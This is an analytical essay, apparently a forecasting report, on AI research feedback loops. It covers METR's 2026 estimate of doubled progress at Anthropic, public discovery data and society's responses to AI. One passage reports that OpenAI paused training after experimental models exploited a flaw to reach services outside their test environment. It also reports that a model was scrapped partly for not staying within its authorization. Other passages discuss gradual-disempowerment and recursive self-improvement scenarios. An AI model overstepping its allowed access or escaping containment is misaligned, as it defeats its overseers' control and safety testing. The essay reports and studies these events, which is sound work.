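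People who expect software to overcome the shortage of compute argue that better researchers can choose their experiments more carefully and use small ones to predict the results of large ones. Sceptics reply that someone eventually has to test an idea at full scale. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence from Gundlach and colleagues that many past improvements in algorithms worked best in large training runs. If all improvements were like this, better algorithms would soon stop helping a company whose compute had stopped growing.

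That evidence comes from years in which compute kept growing, so researchers had reason to look for algorithms that used it. If compute stopped growing, they would have reason to look for algorithms that did more with small runs, as academic groups already do. The relation measured in those years could then change in a way that helps the loop, though nobody knows how much such a search would find.

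Adding more copies of the same AI may help less than Patel's figure suggests, even before compute runs short. In METR's test on the NanoGPT speedrun, AI agents found improvements quickly at first, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run, much sooner than that of human contributors. Cunningham and colleagues take this as a sign that agents soon use up the easy improvements. The result applies to extra copies of an existing model, though, and a more capable model might find improvements that the old one missed.

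A shortage of chips needn't be permanent. Forethought argues that if the software loop is too weak to cause an intelligence explosion by itself, AI could still cause one by improving chip technology and then chip production as well. It thinks acceleration is more likely than not with software alone, and very likely eventually if all three loops operate.

### Naam's estimate that the loop is too weak

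Naam wrote in September 2026 that the self-improvement loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, let alone run away. He still expects very rapid progress, and acknowledges that he could be wrong. Part of his evidence is that OpenAI's agents completed without help only 86% of research tasks that take a person less than 15 minutes. Autonomous self-improvement would require them to complete a series of many tasks, some lasting weeks or months. He also argues that each gain in capability produces a smaller speed-up than the last, that faster progress needs exponentially more money and compute, and that there was no sign yet of acceleration. METR later found, as quoted in *Iron Makes Iron*, that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier rate, which casts doubt on the last point.

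The feedback loop need not be weak even if AI can only complete short tasks on its own. People can divide a project into pieces, hand the pieces to AI and correct the results, and any time they save goes back into AI research. The loop's strength depends on the total gain in research effort, which is much smaller than the gain in a programmer's output. Thomas Kwa of METR uses a formula by Ryan Greenblatt in which research speed depends on labour to the power 0.55 and compute to the power 0.45. Under this formula, making researchers 3.5 times as productive with the same compute only doubles the speed of research.

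The condition that Cunningham and colleagues derived shows how large a gain would match Naam's figure. The rows of the table assume various gains spread over the same 16 ECI points, and all but the first use Kwa's formula. The last two columns give the factor by which the loop would have to strengthen to sustain itself, so a value below 1 means that it already does.

| Researchers' gain in productivity | Gain in research effort | If efficiency triples yearly | If efficiency grows tenfold yearly |
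|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times, counted in full | 4.0 times | 1.8 | 0.8 |
| 4 times | 2.1 times | 3.2 | 1.5 |
| 2.5 times | 1.7 times | 4.9 | 2.3 |
| 2 times | 1.5 times | 6.5 | 3.1 |
| 1.5 times | 1.25 times | 11 | 5.3 |

Kwa's central estimate of the gain to Anthropic's researchers from coding agents is about 2.5 times, which gives 4.9 in the third column, at the lower end of Naam's range. Technical workers surveyed by METR reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which gives 6.5 or more. Naam's figure is therefore plausible if efficiency triples each year, but if it grows tenfold each year, most of these gains imply a much smaller shortfall.

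All these figures are also averages over more than a year, during which AI went from being of doubtful use to writing much of the code. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last eight of the 16 points, the return over those eight would have been about 19% per point, which is above the threshold. A forecaster needs to know how much the next point will add. If returns are rising, an average that starts when AI was barely useful will underestimate that amount.

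### Which measurement would decide it

The most important number is the percentage by which one more ECI point raises total research effort. In a note for METR, Cunningham and Whitfill call the link from capability to algorithmic progress the most uncertain in their model. A company could measure this link by randomly giving some research teams its newest model and others the previous one, with equal compute, and comparing how much each team improves its algorithms. Lines of code or hours saved would be poor substitutes, since a team can write far more code without finding better algorithms.

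Company budgets offer a less direct measure. A company that spends sensibly will fund AI researchers until another dollar there brings no more progress than a dollar spent elsewhere, so their share of the research budget indicates how much they contribute. One estimate that Cunningham and colleagues use implies that an extra ECI point is worth as much as having 15% to 30% more copies of the AI. If it is worth 30% more copies, a company would have to spend about half its research budget on running AI researchers to reach the 15% threshold. If it is worth only 15% more, even the whole budget would fall slightly short. The estimate rests on a 2023 study and may be out of date. Cunningham and colleagues also found almost no data on the share of their research budgets that companies spend on running AI researchers.

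Even a good measurement would describe the loop only at one point in time. If AI does half of all research tasks instantly and people do the rest at their usual speed, research goes twice as fast. With 90% of tasks automated it goes ten times as fast, and with 95% twenty times, so the step from 90% to 95% doubles the speed, just as automating the first half did. If every ECI point automates a similar number of tasks, the return per point rises steeply as fewer tasks remain, until compute or some other input becomes the limit. Models that assume constant elasticities include neither this rise nor the limit that ends it.

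Using a single number for capability causes a related problem. A model could gain several ECI points from mathematics and coding while getting no better at choosing which experiment to run. Each point would then speed up AI research less, even though the index kept rising at its usual pace. A smaller gain from choosing experiments better might speed up research more than ten points from other abilities.

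The basic condition also holds people's decisions fixed, since it describes what would happen if the number of researchers and the stock of chips never changed. Cunningham and colleagues add loops through which revenue pays for more compute, and they discuss local opposition to data centres and political barriers. But none of their graphs has an arrow from AI capability to a regulator's decisions, or to a company's decision to keep its best model out of its own research because it doesn't trust the model.

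## How strong the research feedback was in 2026

A company's internal records should show the strength of this loop better than public data can, and in 2026 Anthropic let outsiders examine some of its records. METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October, and METR published its findings on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

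### What METR could examine

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's estimate took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. METR held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic staff and analysed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. It took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for data analysis.

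The data included models that Anthropic hadn't released. The Indian Express lists three, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, whose training ended in July, August–September and September–October respectively. A company can use a model in its own research long before releasing it, so anyone who relies on public releases learns late about a change in pace.

Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR says it removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". For now, outsiders have to take METR's explanation of the acceleration largely on trust. METR adds that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that neither its own researchers nor Anthropic's were sure how to combine them. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam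 McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details would show competitors how to go faster. He wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and promised a report with the company's own analysis.

### About twice the earlier pace

METR compared Anthropic's recent progress with its progress between March 2024 and October 2025. Since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's own index, the AECI, had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). After weighing other evidence too, most of the METR staff involved judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3.

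The choice of method mattered more than the confidence interval suggests. With other ways of analysing the same scores, METR got anything from 1.1, which is hardly an acceleration, to 2.9. When it included models from all developers, it got 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two explanations that METR considered for this lower figure. The scores of Anthropic's earlier models may have been too low, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. If the earlier scores were too low, the later models improved less than it seemed, and 1.9 overstates the acceleration.

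Benjamin Todd had raised a similar possibility in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, when Claude Mythos Preview scored well above Anthropic's earlier trend. He wrote that the company had been lagging on the ECI and might simply have caught up. Catching up would raise Anthropic's pace for a while without raising the industry's. But the figure of 1.4 could also be too low, since the only unreleased models METR had access to were Anthropic's.

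Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports two more of METR's cautions. The index may exaggerate the real improvement because it measures tasks that are easy to check. Growth between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow. If the normal pace was 20% higher than METR's baseline, the 1.9 figure falls to about 1.6.

Anthropic's estimate was close to METR's, although the public version looked lower. According to Brinsa, the company's public risk report of August put the speed-up from AI at a factor of less than 2, while a private version gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true factor exceeded 2. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version. It concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration", as quoted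 in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. A rule that depends on whether the factor is slightly below or slightly above 2 is nearly impossible to apply with evidence this imprecise.

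### How much of the acceleration came from AI

METR guesses that most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%, is due to AI, but it calls this number very uncertain. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It also thinks factors besides AI probably contributed to the first part of the acceleration, in late 2025.

The guess implies that AI makes progress about 1.7 times as fast. If the new pace is twice the old one and AI accounts for 80% of the difference, progress without AI's extra help would run at 1.2 times the old pace. Employees gave much higher estimates in informal polls on Slack, the company's chat system. On average, they estimated that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, double what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Infobae notes that METR treated the polls as very weak evidence. People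 answered them with little effort, and a gain for one person isn't the same as a gain for the whole company.

A rough calculation gives the gain in individual productivity that would fit METR's guess. In Greenblatt's formula, research speed rises with labour to the power 0.55 if compute stays the same, so making research 1.7 times as fast requires researchers to be 2.5 times as productive. But growing training compute also contributed to the old pace, and better research assistants don't speed up that part. If the old pace is set to 1 and we suppose that compute growth supplied 0.5 of it, everything else would have run at 0.7 without AI's extra help and now runs at 1.5. That 2.1-fold speedup requires researchers to be four times as productive.

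These two answers, 2.5 and 4, match Kwa's central estimate and the earlier survey of Anthropic's staff. Kwa started from Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. He argues that, if the code is of similar quality, every standard economic model he tried implies that coding agents alone more than doubled a researcher's output. Others at METR disagree. The match is reassuring, but it isn't independent confirmation, because METR's staff knew of such estimates when they made their guess.

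A twelvefold gain fits METR's range much less well, because even if compute supplied half of the old pace, the formula would put the new pace at 3.2, above the top of that range. The polls could still be partly right about October, because a research idea from October improves only the models trained afterwards.

Nearly all of this help went to people, who then improved the models. Anthropic's staff told METR that research advanced mainly with AI assistance, not through fully autonomous AI contributions, though METR saw signs that autonomous work would soon matter more. According to McCandlish, METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

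An experiment from July 2026 suggests what people still contributed to research. In *Can AI Agents Conduct Open-Ended AI Research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 unpublished research questions from NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both resulting papers. A further run on one of the questions with GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar result. Nature's *AI isn't ready to research itself* (2026) concluded that the agentic system had developed the concepts successfully but had not impressed the authors.

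Two papers are a very small sample, and people who have already answered a question may judge a different answer harshly, though they also know best what a good answer looks like. The result agrees with METR's finding that models do worse on tasks that need judgment, and it fits a loop in which AI speeds up building and testing ideas much more than choosing them. Newer models have since surpassed both models, so the result is a poor guide to how long this pattern will last.

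### Whether more spending explains it

Garicano and Imas think AI research probably follows the pattern that Bloom and colleagues found across many industries in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, in which each advance takes more effort than the last. If they are right, Anthropic must have greatly increased its research effort to double its pace. With the exponent used earlier (p = 0.6), doubling the pace takes 3.2 times the effort.

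Todd had suggested that some of that effort may have come from an unusually big increase in training compute that Anthropic couldn't repeat. Mythos cost about five times as much to use as earlier models, so it was probably about five times as large. METR, which had the compute records, rules out such an increase as the cause of the acceleration as a whole. Other inputs, such as staff, training data and the chips that run experiments, could still have grown faster than before.

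The hardest input to classify is the money a company spends on running its own models as research assistants. If Anthropic doubles that budget, an economist could correctly count the result as more spending, and METR could correctly count it as more help from AI. The difference matters for the feedback loop because a company can't keep doubling a budget for long, whereas a better model does more research per dollar, and it is this gain that feeds back into research and grows. METR's 80% figure doesn't separate the effect of a larger budget from that of a better model, at least in what Anthropic allowed METR to publish.

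"Due to AI" and "due to a self-sustaining loop" are different claims, and the evidence for the first is much better. Training compute at Anthropic was still growing, though no faster than before. A self-sustaining loop wouldn't need that growth, but nobody has observed a leading company whose training compute wasn't growing.

### Discoveries that anyone can count

If AI has made research much faster, public records of discoveries might show it. Cunningham and Rush (2026), in *Have We Seen an Acceleration in Discoveries?*, looked for changes of slope in every public series they could find. They marked January 2026 as a concrete date when AI's effects might start to show. AI agents collected and analysed the data. Cunningham and Rush audited the results but expect some mistakes to remain.

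They found the sharpest break in security vulnerabilities, which are software flaws that attackers can exploit. The table gives their counts for four suppliers of widely used software. The third column scales the part-year figures up to a full year.

| Software | Reported in 2025 | Reported in 2026 | 2026 rate relative to 2025 | Share credited to AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cURL | 9 | 36 by 24 June | 8.3 times | 42% |
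| OpenSSL | 6 | 39 by 5 August | 11 times | 46% |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 by 4 August | 2.8 times | 11% |
| Microsoft | 1,243 | 1,927 by 11 August | 2.5 times | 1.3% |

The last column is puzzling because reports at Microsoft more than doubled, yet hardly any mention AI. Either people use AI without saying so, or they are searching harder by every method because they fear AI-assisted attackers. The counts also overstate the growth in important findings, since more severe flaws have increased less. In the first half of 2026, the number of reported flaws rose by 45% on the previous six months, but the number known to have been exploited rose by only 10%. That gap may narrow, because exploitation can follow a report by months or years.

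In mathematics, Cunningham and Rush think an acceleration is likely but hard to measure. Submissions in combinatorics to a public archive of papers rose from 377 in January 2026 to 743 in July, but this count doesn't measure the quality of the papers. Counting solutions to famous open problems avoids this difficulty but leaves very few cases. In 2026, AI helped solve two problems from lists of famous open problems and half of a third. These results include a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which the mathematician Stephen Smale put on his 1998 list of problems for the next century.

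The third group of series is the most relevant to AI research, because it tracks how fast people make algorithms more efficient. Cunningham and Rush found no clear acceleration in any of its seven series. The chess program Stockfish has gained about 50 rating points a year on fixed hardware since 2013. Gurobi, a commercial program for planning and scheduling problems, became 13% faster in its 2022 release and 0.6% faster in its 2025 release. AI set the latest acknowledged record for training a small image classifier, cutting the time by about 23%, but earlier records brought gains of similar size. The five AI contributions to the NanoGPT speedrun account for a fairly small share of its progress.

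This looks hard to reconcile with a doubled pace at Anthropic. Ease of checking can't be the whole explanation, because a computer can score a chess program or a training run at least as easily as it can confirm a software flaw. Cunningham and Rush suggest other reasons, including that people may have spent far more money on searching for vulnerabilities, that AI may be better suited to that search, and that AI companies may keep their best algorithms secret. Anthropic also limited how much Claude Fable 5 would help with requests aimed at developing frontier language models, so outsiders working on algorithms may have had weaker assistants than Anthropic's own staff.

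Another possible explanation is that finding software flaws and improving algorithms are different kinds of search. Old software contains many flaws that nobody had the patience to look for, and an AI system that works cheaply and without tiring can find them quickly. A well-optimized algorithm has no similar backlog of easy improvements, so each improvement has to build on the last. If this is right, reports of vulnerabilities will eventually fall again as the old flaws run out. Progress at an AI company probably involves both kinds of search, since its code is new and changes constantly but many people have worked on its central algorithms for years.

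The study is also older than METR's assessment. Its data end in early August, before Model 4, and perhaps Model 3, had finished training. It is good evidence that AI hadn't transformed public algorithmic research by the summer of 2026, but weak evidence about what was happening inside the companies.

### One acceleration, three continuations

Even if METR's estimate is exactly right, a year of doubled pace could be followed by very different futures. Suppose a company's models used to gain 14 points a year on a capability index, or 7 every half-year, and then gained 27 points in the year to October 2026. The table shows three ways this could have happened and the half-years that would follow in each case.

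| Half-year | One-off jump | Faster steady pace | Runaway growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 to April 2026 | 20 | 13.5 | 9 |
| April to October 2026 | 7 | 13.5 | 18 |
| October 2026 to April 2027 | 7 | 13.5 | 36 |
| April to October 2027 | 7 | 13.5 | 72 |

In the first column, one improvement brings 13 extra points and the old pace then resumes. The cause could be a new training method or an early model that happened to be unusually large. In the second, the pace rises once and stays at the higher level. If each point multiplies the length of tasks a model can do by the same factor, that length grows exponentially with a shorter doubling time. In the third, each half-year's gain makes the next one larger, as we would expect from a strong research loop. The first two rows add up to 27 in every column, so we can't distinguish these cases using the average for the year.

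The order of events within the year can help distinguish a single jump from a lasting increase in pace. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes that people who saw only the public models could argue that progress jumped once, at Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace, but not once they include the unreleased models in METR's data. The estimate also rose, from the 1.7 that Anthropic published with its Haiku 5.5 model to the 1.9 that METR got by adding newer models. After a single early jump, later models should pull the average down because they return to the old pace. The average should stay about the same if the pace is faster but steady, and rise if growth is runaway.

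This is evidence against the one-off jump, though it doesn't rule out two jumps in a row. It barely helps distinguish between the other two columns, because a change from 1.7 to 1.9 is small compared with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Mowshowitz thinks that a naive extrapolation leads to full recursive self-improvement in less than a year. That requires something like the third column, and one year of data from one company isn't yet enough to establish that.

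Another half-year of scores would help more than further analysis of the existing ones. In the example, the gains by April 2027 would be 7, 13.5 and 36 points, which are far enough apart to distinguish even with considerable measurement error. The scores would need to include unreleased models, dated by when their training ended, because otherwise a company that delays its releases would appear to slow down. Finding the same break at other companies would also make it less likely that Anthropic was just catching up.

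If the feedback is just below or just above the strength needed for runaway growth, a faster steady pace and runaway growth could still look alike for a while. A shortage of chips or money could help distinguish them by slowing the growth of a company's compute. If the company's models kept improving at the same pace, AI labour would have to be making up the difference. If progress slowed along with compute, the loop would still depend on spending. The randomized comparison of research teams described earlier would give an answer sooner because it doesn't require waiting for a shortage.

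Any of the three could also run into a limit. METR saw no evidence of a major bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data that would stop further progress within twelve months, but it had changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times during the assessment and had no confidence in this conclusion. Anthropic redacted the analysis behind the conclusion. Outsiders couldn't fill that gap with more data on the index, because they would need to know about the inputs, such as how many large experiments the available chips allow and how much useful training data remains.

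## How society feeds back on AI progress and on forecasts of it

Chips and training data limit how fast a company can improve its models, but so can a decision to delay training. On 30 November 2026, less than four weeks after METR published its estimate of a doubled pace at Anthropic, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that it would postpone the initial training of its next model. None of the models of research feedback described so far could have predicted that decision. Whether such decisions can change the course of AI or only delay it by a few weeks is an old question about technology in general.

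### Technological determinism

Technological determinism is the view that technology shapes society much more than society shapes technology. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, distinguishes a strong form, in which technology develops by its own logic and determines social change, from a weak form, in which society has some influence but technical momentum still dominates.

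Jedlička, a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, thinks neither form fits much of history. He borrows an image from Roland's *War and Technology* (2016), in which an invention opens a door but people decide whether to go through it. People often choose which technologies to develop, too. The internet, for instance, grew out of a research project that the US military paid for during the Cold War.

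Competition is a better argument for technological determinism than any inner logic of machines. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) cites the political scientist Allan Dafoe, who argued that economic and military rivalry constrains what happens on a large scale even if everyone is free to make uncompetitive choices for a while. A company or country can turn down a useful technology, but it then loses ground to those that adopt it. Vinge argues along these lines when he claims that a ban on automation merely lets someone else automate first. Refuting this argument would take evidence that restraint can last or that rivals will join in, not just examples of people making free choices.

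### How AI could wear out society's brakes

Jedlička objects that even the AI scenarios that include society count only the feedbacks that amplify a trend. One of his two main examples, *Gradual Disempowerment*, describes how people could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state without any sudden AI takeover. In the other, a scenario by Atoosa Kasirzadeh, harms such as manipulation, surveillance and economic disruption build up until a shock makes society collapse.

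Kulveit and colleagues observe that institutions serve people partly because they need them. In the United States, payments for labour make up about 60% of GDP, and consumer spending about 70%. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and even a dictator's police can refuse orders. If AI takes over this work, institutions will need people less. Kulveit and colleagues compare the result to states funded by oil revenue, which can be less responsive to their citizens because they hardly tax them.

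Several feedback loops would then lead to more automation. Companies that replace staff with AI grow richer and can lobby against limits on AI, which lets them replace more staff. The expectation of automation also helps bring it about, because firms and workers stop investing in skills that a machine may soon supply.

Kulveit and colleagues also argue that each way society might try to stop this creates a new weakness. A government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income, but citizens would then depend on a state that no longer depended on them. A country could restrict AI, but companies will try harder to get around a restriction the more money it costs them, and countries without restrictions will gain an advantage. Kulveit and colleagues therefore expect limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps.

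Kulveit and colleagues' scenario also includes negative feedback. They argue that AI will weaken it, but they think people can still intervene. Jedlička's criticism is stronger on conflict. Kulveit and colleagues write that a state with advanced AI might predict and shut down unrest before it could put pressure on anyone. That would defeat a revolt only if the state had such systems before the revolt began. People keep their leverage until AI has replaced much of their work, and during that time they can strike, vote and demand regulation. Kulveit and colleagues don't estimate how long that period will last or how much people could achieve in it.

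### The social singularity

Jedlička fills this gap with mechanisms from history and the social sciences. People respond to what they believe AI is doing, so whether AI caused a round of layoffs may matter less than whether the public blames it. Groups then organize around these beliefs. Jedlička imagines "AI-loyalists", whose livelihoods depend on the industry, opposing "anti-AI radicals", who have lost work or autonomy because of it.

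Some decisions also become hard to reverse. In 1846 a single act of the British parliament settled a long fight between railway companies over track width. Countries with different institutions will probably adopt AI at different speeds, and so will individuals, since some grow attached to AI companions while others feel that AI threatens their freedom.

Only some of these mechanisms would slow AI progress. Loyalists would speed it up, and a decision that is hard to reverse can lock in expansion as easily as restriction. The historical cases don't show a very strong slowing effect either. The Luddites broke textile machines in 1811–12, and farm labourers broke threshing machines in the early 1830s, but Jedlička says the direct impact of such revolts was often short-lived. His mechanisms widen the range of plausible futures, as he intended, but they don't show that progress is more likely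 to be slow than fast.

His main proposal is to separate two events that most forecasts merge. A technological singularity would be a threshold in AI. A "social singularity" would be an abrupt change in society because people expect that threshold, whether or not AI reaches it. Protest or slow regulation alone wouldn't qualify. The response would have to be strong enough to redirect how people develop, deploy or govern AI, and it could prevent the technological singularity that people expected.

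The distinction is useful but hard to test. Jedlička doesn't specify how strong the response has to be, and he thinks its timing is hard to predict, so someone could call almost any political upheaval a social singularity afterwards. He offers the idea as a way to find scenarios that others have missed, not as a predictive model.

### A dispute about how to read history

Fisher and Severini think that arguments about the future of AI are mostly arguments about history. They contrast "transformationalists", who expect AI to change society profoundly, with skeptics. Some transformationalists, like Kurzweil, consider the change inevitable, while others consider it likely. Among the skeptics, Modis makes long-range forecasts but fits different curves, whereas the philosopher Margaret Boden doubts that anyone can make such forecasts.

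The two sides disagree about whether a machine can be intelligent, how far ahead it makes sense to predict, and whether innovations will come faster than bottlenecks. Fisher and Severini argue that science can't prove an answer to any of these questions, and that people answer them from their beliefs about how history works. The historian Henry Adams had noticed that coal output kept doubling. In 1909 he extended the pattern to human thought and, without using information about any particular machine, expected progress to resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025.

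They are right about forecasts that cover many decades, but less so about forecasts for the next few years. Whether a machine is truly intelligent hardly matters to a forecast about which tasks it can do. Whether innovations will outpace bottlenecks is much the same question as whether extra research effort outweighs the growing difficulty of finding ideas, which a company could measure by experiment. A forecaster still needs history to judge how long the measured relation will last. Someone who uses computer chips as the precedent will probably expect it to last longer than someone who uses world population.

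### Amplifying and damping feedback in 2026

Investment clearly amplified AI progress in 2026 through a feedback loop. Better models attract customers and investors, whose money buys the chips used to train even better models. Tom's Hardware reported that Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon planned to spend about $725 billion on capital investment that year, 77% more than in 2025. Anthropic raised $81 billion when it went public on 19 November, the largest initial public offering on record, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

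The same two companies also slowed their own AI development. In September, OpenAI suspended training of its most capable models after experimental models exploited a flaw to reach services outside their test environment. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) reports that training resumed 11 days later, on 1 October. OpenAI scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because the model wasn't good enough at staying within its authorization. Anthropic moved the initial training of its latest model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, and said it would wait longer if it wasn't satisfied with progress on safety.

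These delays are short even compared with the fastest trend, in which the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months. At that rate, losing 11 days of progress would make the time horizon about 7% shorter than it would otherwise have been, and losing six weeks would make it about 23% shorter. The real effects were probably smaller, because other research continued. Bloomberg reports that OpenAI released the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, nearly two months after scrapping GPT-6.1. Longer restraint is possible, though. According to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026), which relays a report by Axios, employees of both companies said some unreleased models might never reach the public. Neither company has announced a general halt.

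A single event can also involve both kinds of feedback. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day Amodei announced the delay. Many things can move a share price in a day, but the delay evidently didn't drive investors away, and a higher share price makes it easier to raise money for chips. A model that simply subtracted pauses from investment would leave out this connection between them.

Competition seems to have limited restraint but not prevented it. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI said its pause put it at a competitive disadvantage, and that it had to make such choices without knowing whether other companies had comparable standards. Its leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, proposed shared limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. Developers could raise these limits as safety techniques improved, but the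 proposal left open how anyone would enforce them.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that the chance of disaster from building AI isn't fixed, because people's choices change it. But he considers a complete stop infeasible and doesn't want authoritarian states to develop powerful AI first. He proposes laws that would block the training or deployment of models above certain capability thresholds unless safety had kept up. Both companies have thus tried to slow down while looking for rules that would also bind their rivals, as one would expect if competition strongly affects their decisions but doesn't fully determine them.

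Lawmakers have both introduced and delayed AI rules. New York's RAISE Act, which regulates developers of the most capable models, takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq. The European Union postponed its requirements for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, the National Law Review reported in July.

Most companies have been slow to start using AI. The share of US firms using it rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, going by answers to the same Census Bureau survey question cited in the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* and Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment*, both from August 2026. If the share keeps rising by 6 points a year, it will reach half of all firms in almost five years. If it instead follows an S-curve with a ceiling of 100%, fitted to the same two figures, it will take about three and a half years.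 By comparison, an AI time horizon that doubles every 3.6 months grows almost fivefold in eight months.

On his blog Noahpinion, the economist Noah Smith writes that daily life, employment and productivity have changed surprisingly little, given what AI can do. One explanation he considers is that rules and other frictions slow its adoption. Slow adoption reduces the revenue that can pay for chips, but it does little to slow AI research, because the research loop runs inside a few companies that already use AI heavily. It may even weaken another constraint on AI progress. If few people lose their jobs, fewer will demand restrictions, and the reaction that Jedlička expects will come later.

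### Why a late reaction is so costly

The timing of a reaction matters because capability continues to grow in the meantime. If capability doubles every d months and society reacts L months after it crosses a threshold, then by the time of the reaction it exceeds the threshold by a factor of

2^(L/d)

The table uses doubling times of six months, the 3.6 months reported for METR's newest tasks, and three months.

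| Delay before society reacts | Doubling every 6 months | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 3 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.4 times | 1.8 times | 2 times |
| 1 year | 4 times | 10 times | 16 times |
| 2 years | 16 times | 102 times | 256 times |

Suppose a government wants to act when AI can complete tasks that take a person a 40-hour week, but needs a year to pass a law. If the length of the tasks AI can complete doubles every six months, it will have grown to about a month of work by the time the law passes. If it doubles every three months, it will have grown to about four months. Halving the doubling time squares the factor by which task length grows during the delay, so a law-making process that was fast enough for one technology can be much too slow for another.

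This calculation assumes that the reaction stops growth completely. If the reaction only doubles the doubling time, the overshoot after another year is 8-fold in the slower case and 64-fold in the faster one. There is also a delay between passing a law and applying it. New York had finalized the RAISE Act by April 2026, roughly nine months before it applies. In that time, a time horizon that doubles every 3.6 months would grow more than fivefold.

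A government could avoid the overshoot by acting on a forecast, before AI crosses the threshold. Anthropic's delay was an early reaction of this sort, since Amodei said no specific incident had prompted it. But acting early means acting on weaker evidence. If the forecast is wrong and progress would have stalled anyway, the restriction has drawbacks and no benefit.

### World3 and the limits to growth

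Researchers have tried to include society's reactions in models since at least 1972, when Donella Meadows, Dennis Meadows and their colleagues published *The Limits to Growth*. Their computer model, World3, simulates the world's population, food, industry, pollution and non-renewable resources from 1900 to 2100.

World3 consists of feedback loops. Part of what factories produce goes into building more factories, while old factories wear out. As people use up the best mineral deposits, extraction takes more capital and leaves less for new factories. In the standard run, investment eventually falls below the level needed to replace worn-out factories. Industry then collapses, food production follows, and population declines during the twenty-first century. When the researchers doubled the available resources, growth lasted longer but ended in a pollution crisis.

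World3, the model behind *The Limits to Growth*, includes some of the reactions that simpler forecasts leave out. Its families want fewer children as they become richer, which is the change that made von Foerster's population formula fail. It also includes delays, such as the time between the release of a pollutant and the damage it does, which cause much of the overshoot. Policies that stabilize the simulated world when introduced in 1975 no longer do so in a run that introduces them in 2000. But the user chooses these policies, and the model does not simulate people changing course in response to its forecasts.

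Economists objected that World3 has no prices. When a metal becomes scarce, its price rises, so people use less of it, recycle more and look for substitutes. Researchers at the University of Sussex argued in 1973 that adding steady technical progress to the parts of the model that lacked it would postpone the collapse indefinitely. Jedlička makes the same sort of criticism of AI scenarios, but the damping feedback he finds missing would slow growth, whereas the one World3's critics found missing would let growth continue.

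Later comparisons haven't settled the matter. Graham Turner found in 2008 that data for 1970 to 2000 matched the standard run well. In 2021, Gaya Herrington compared four scenarios with more recent data and found that two others fit best, one with doubled resources and one with rapid technical progress. Growth stops in both, but only the first ends in collapse. The scenarios had barely diverged by the time her data ended, so a good match over fifty years couldn't show which future to expect, just as early data can't distinguish an S-curve from an exponential.

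### What Epoch AI's model of AI and the economy includes

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) is a more recent model that links AI development to the whole economy. In the model, spending on chips and research increases "effective compute", which combines the amount of computing with improvements in algorithms. More effective compute automates a larger share of work tasks, which raises output, and part of that output is reinvested in AI.

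In GATE, a single well-meaning planner sets saving and investment to give people the most consumption over time, so investment isn't a fixed share of output. Expanding the stock of chips too fast becomes expensive, and tasks that AI can't do limit the gains from automating the others. Users can add uncertainty, so that the planner updates its beliefs when automation is faster or slower than expected. They can also cap the size of training runs or tax hardware to see how much this delays automation.

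GATE can't represent many of the events of 2026. It has a single planner and no rival companies, so, as Epoch AI notes, it can't show how market concentration affects a company's decision to hold back a model. It also leaves out laws that would reserve certain jobs, such as judging, for people. Its list of tasks is fixed, so no new kinds of work appear. Investment in GATE responds to AI progress, but politics doesn't, so caps and taxes take effect when the user switches them on, whatever AI has done by then.

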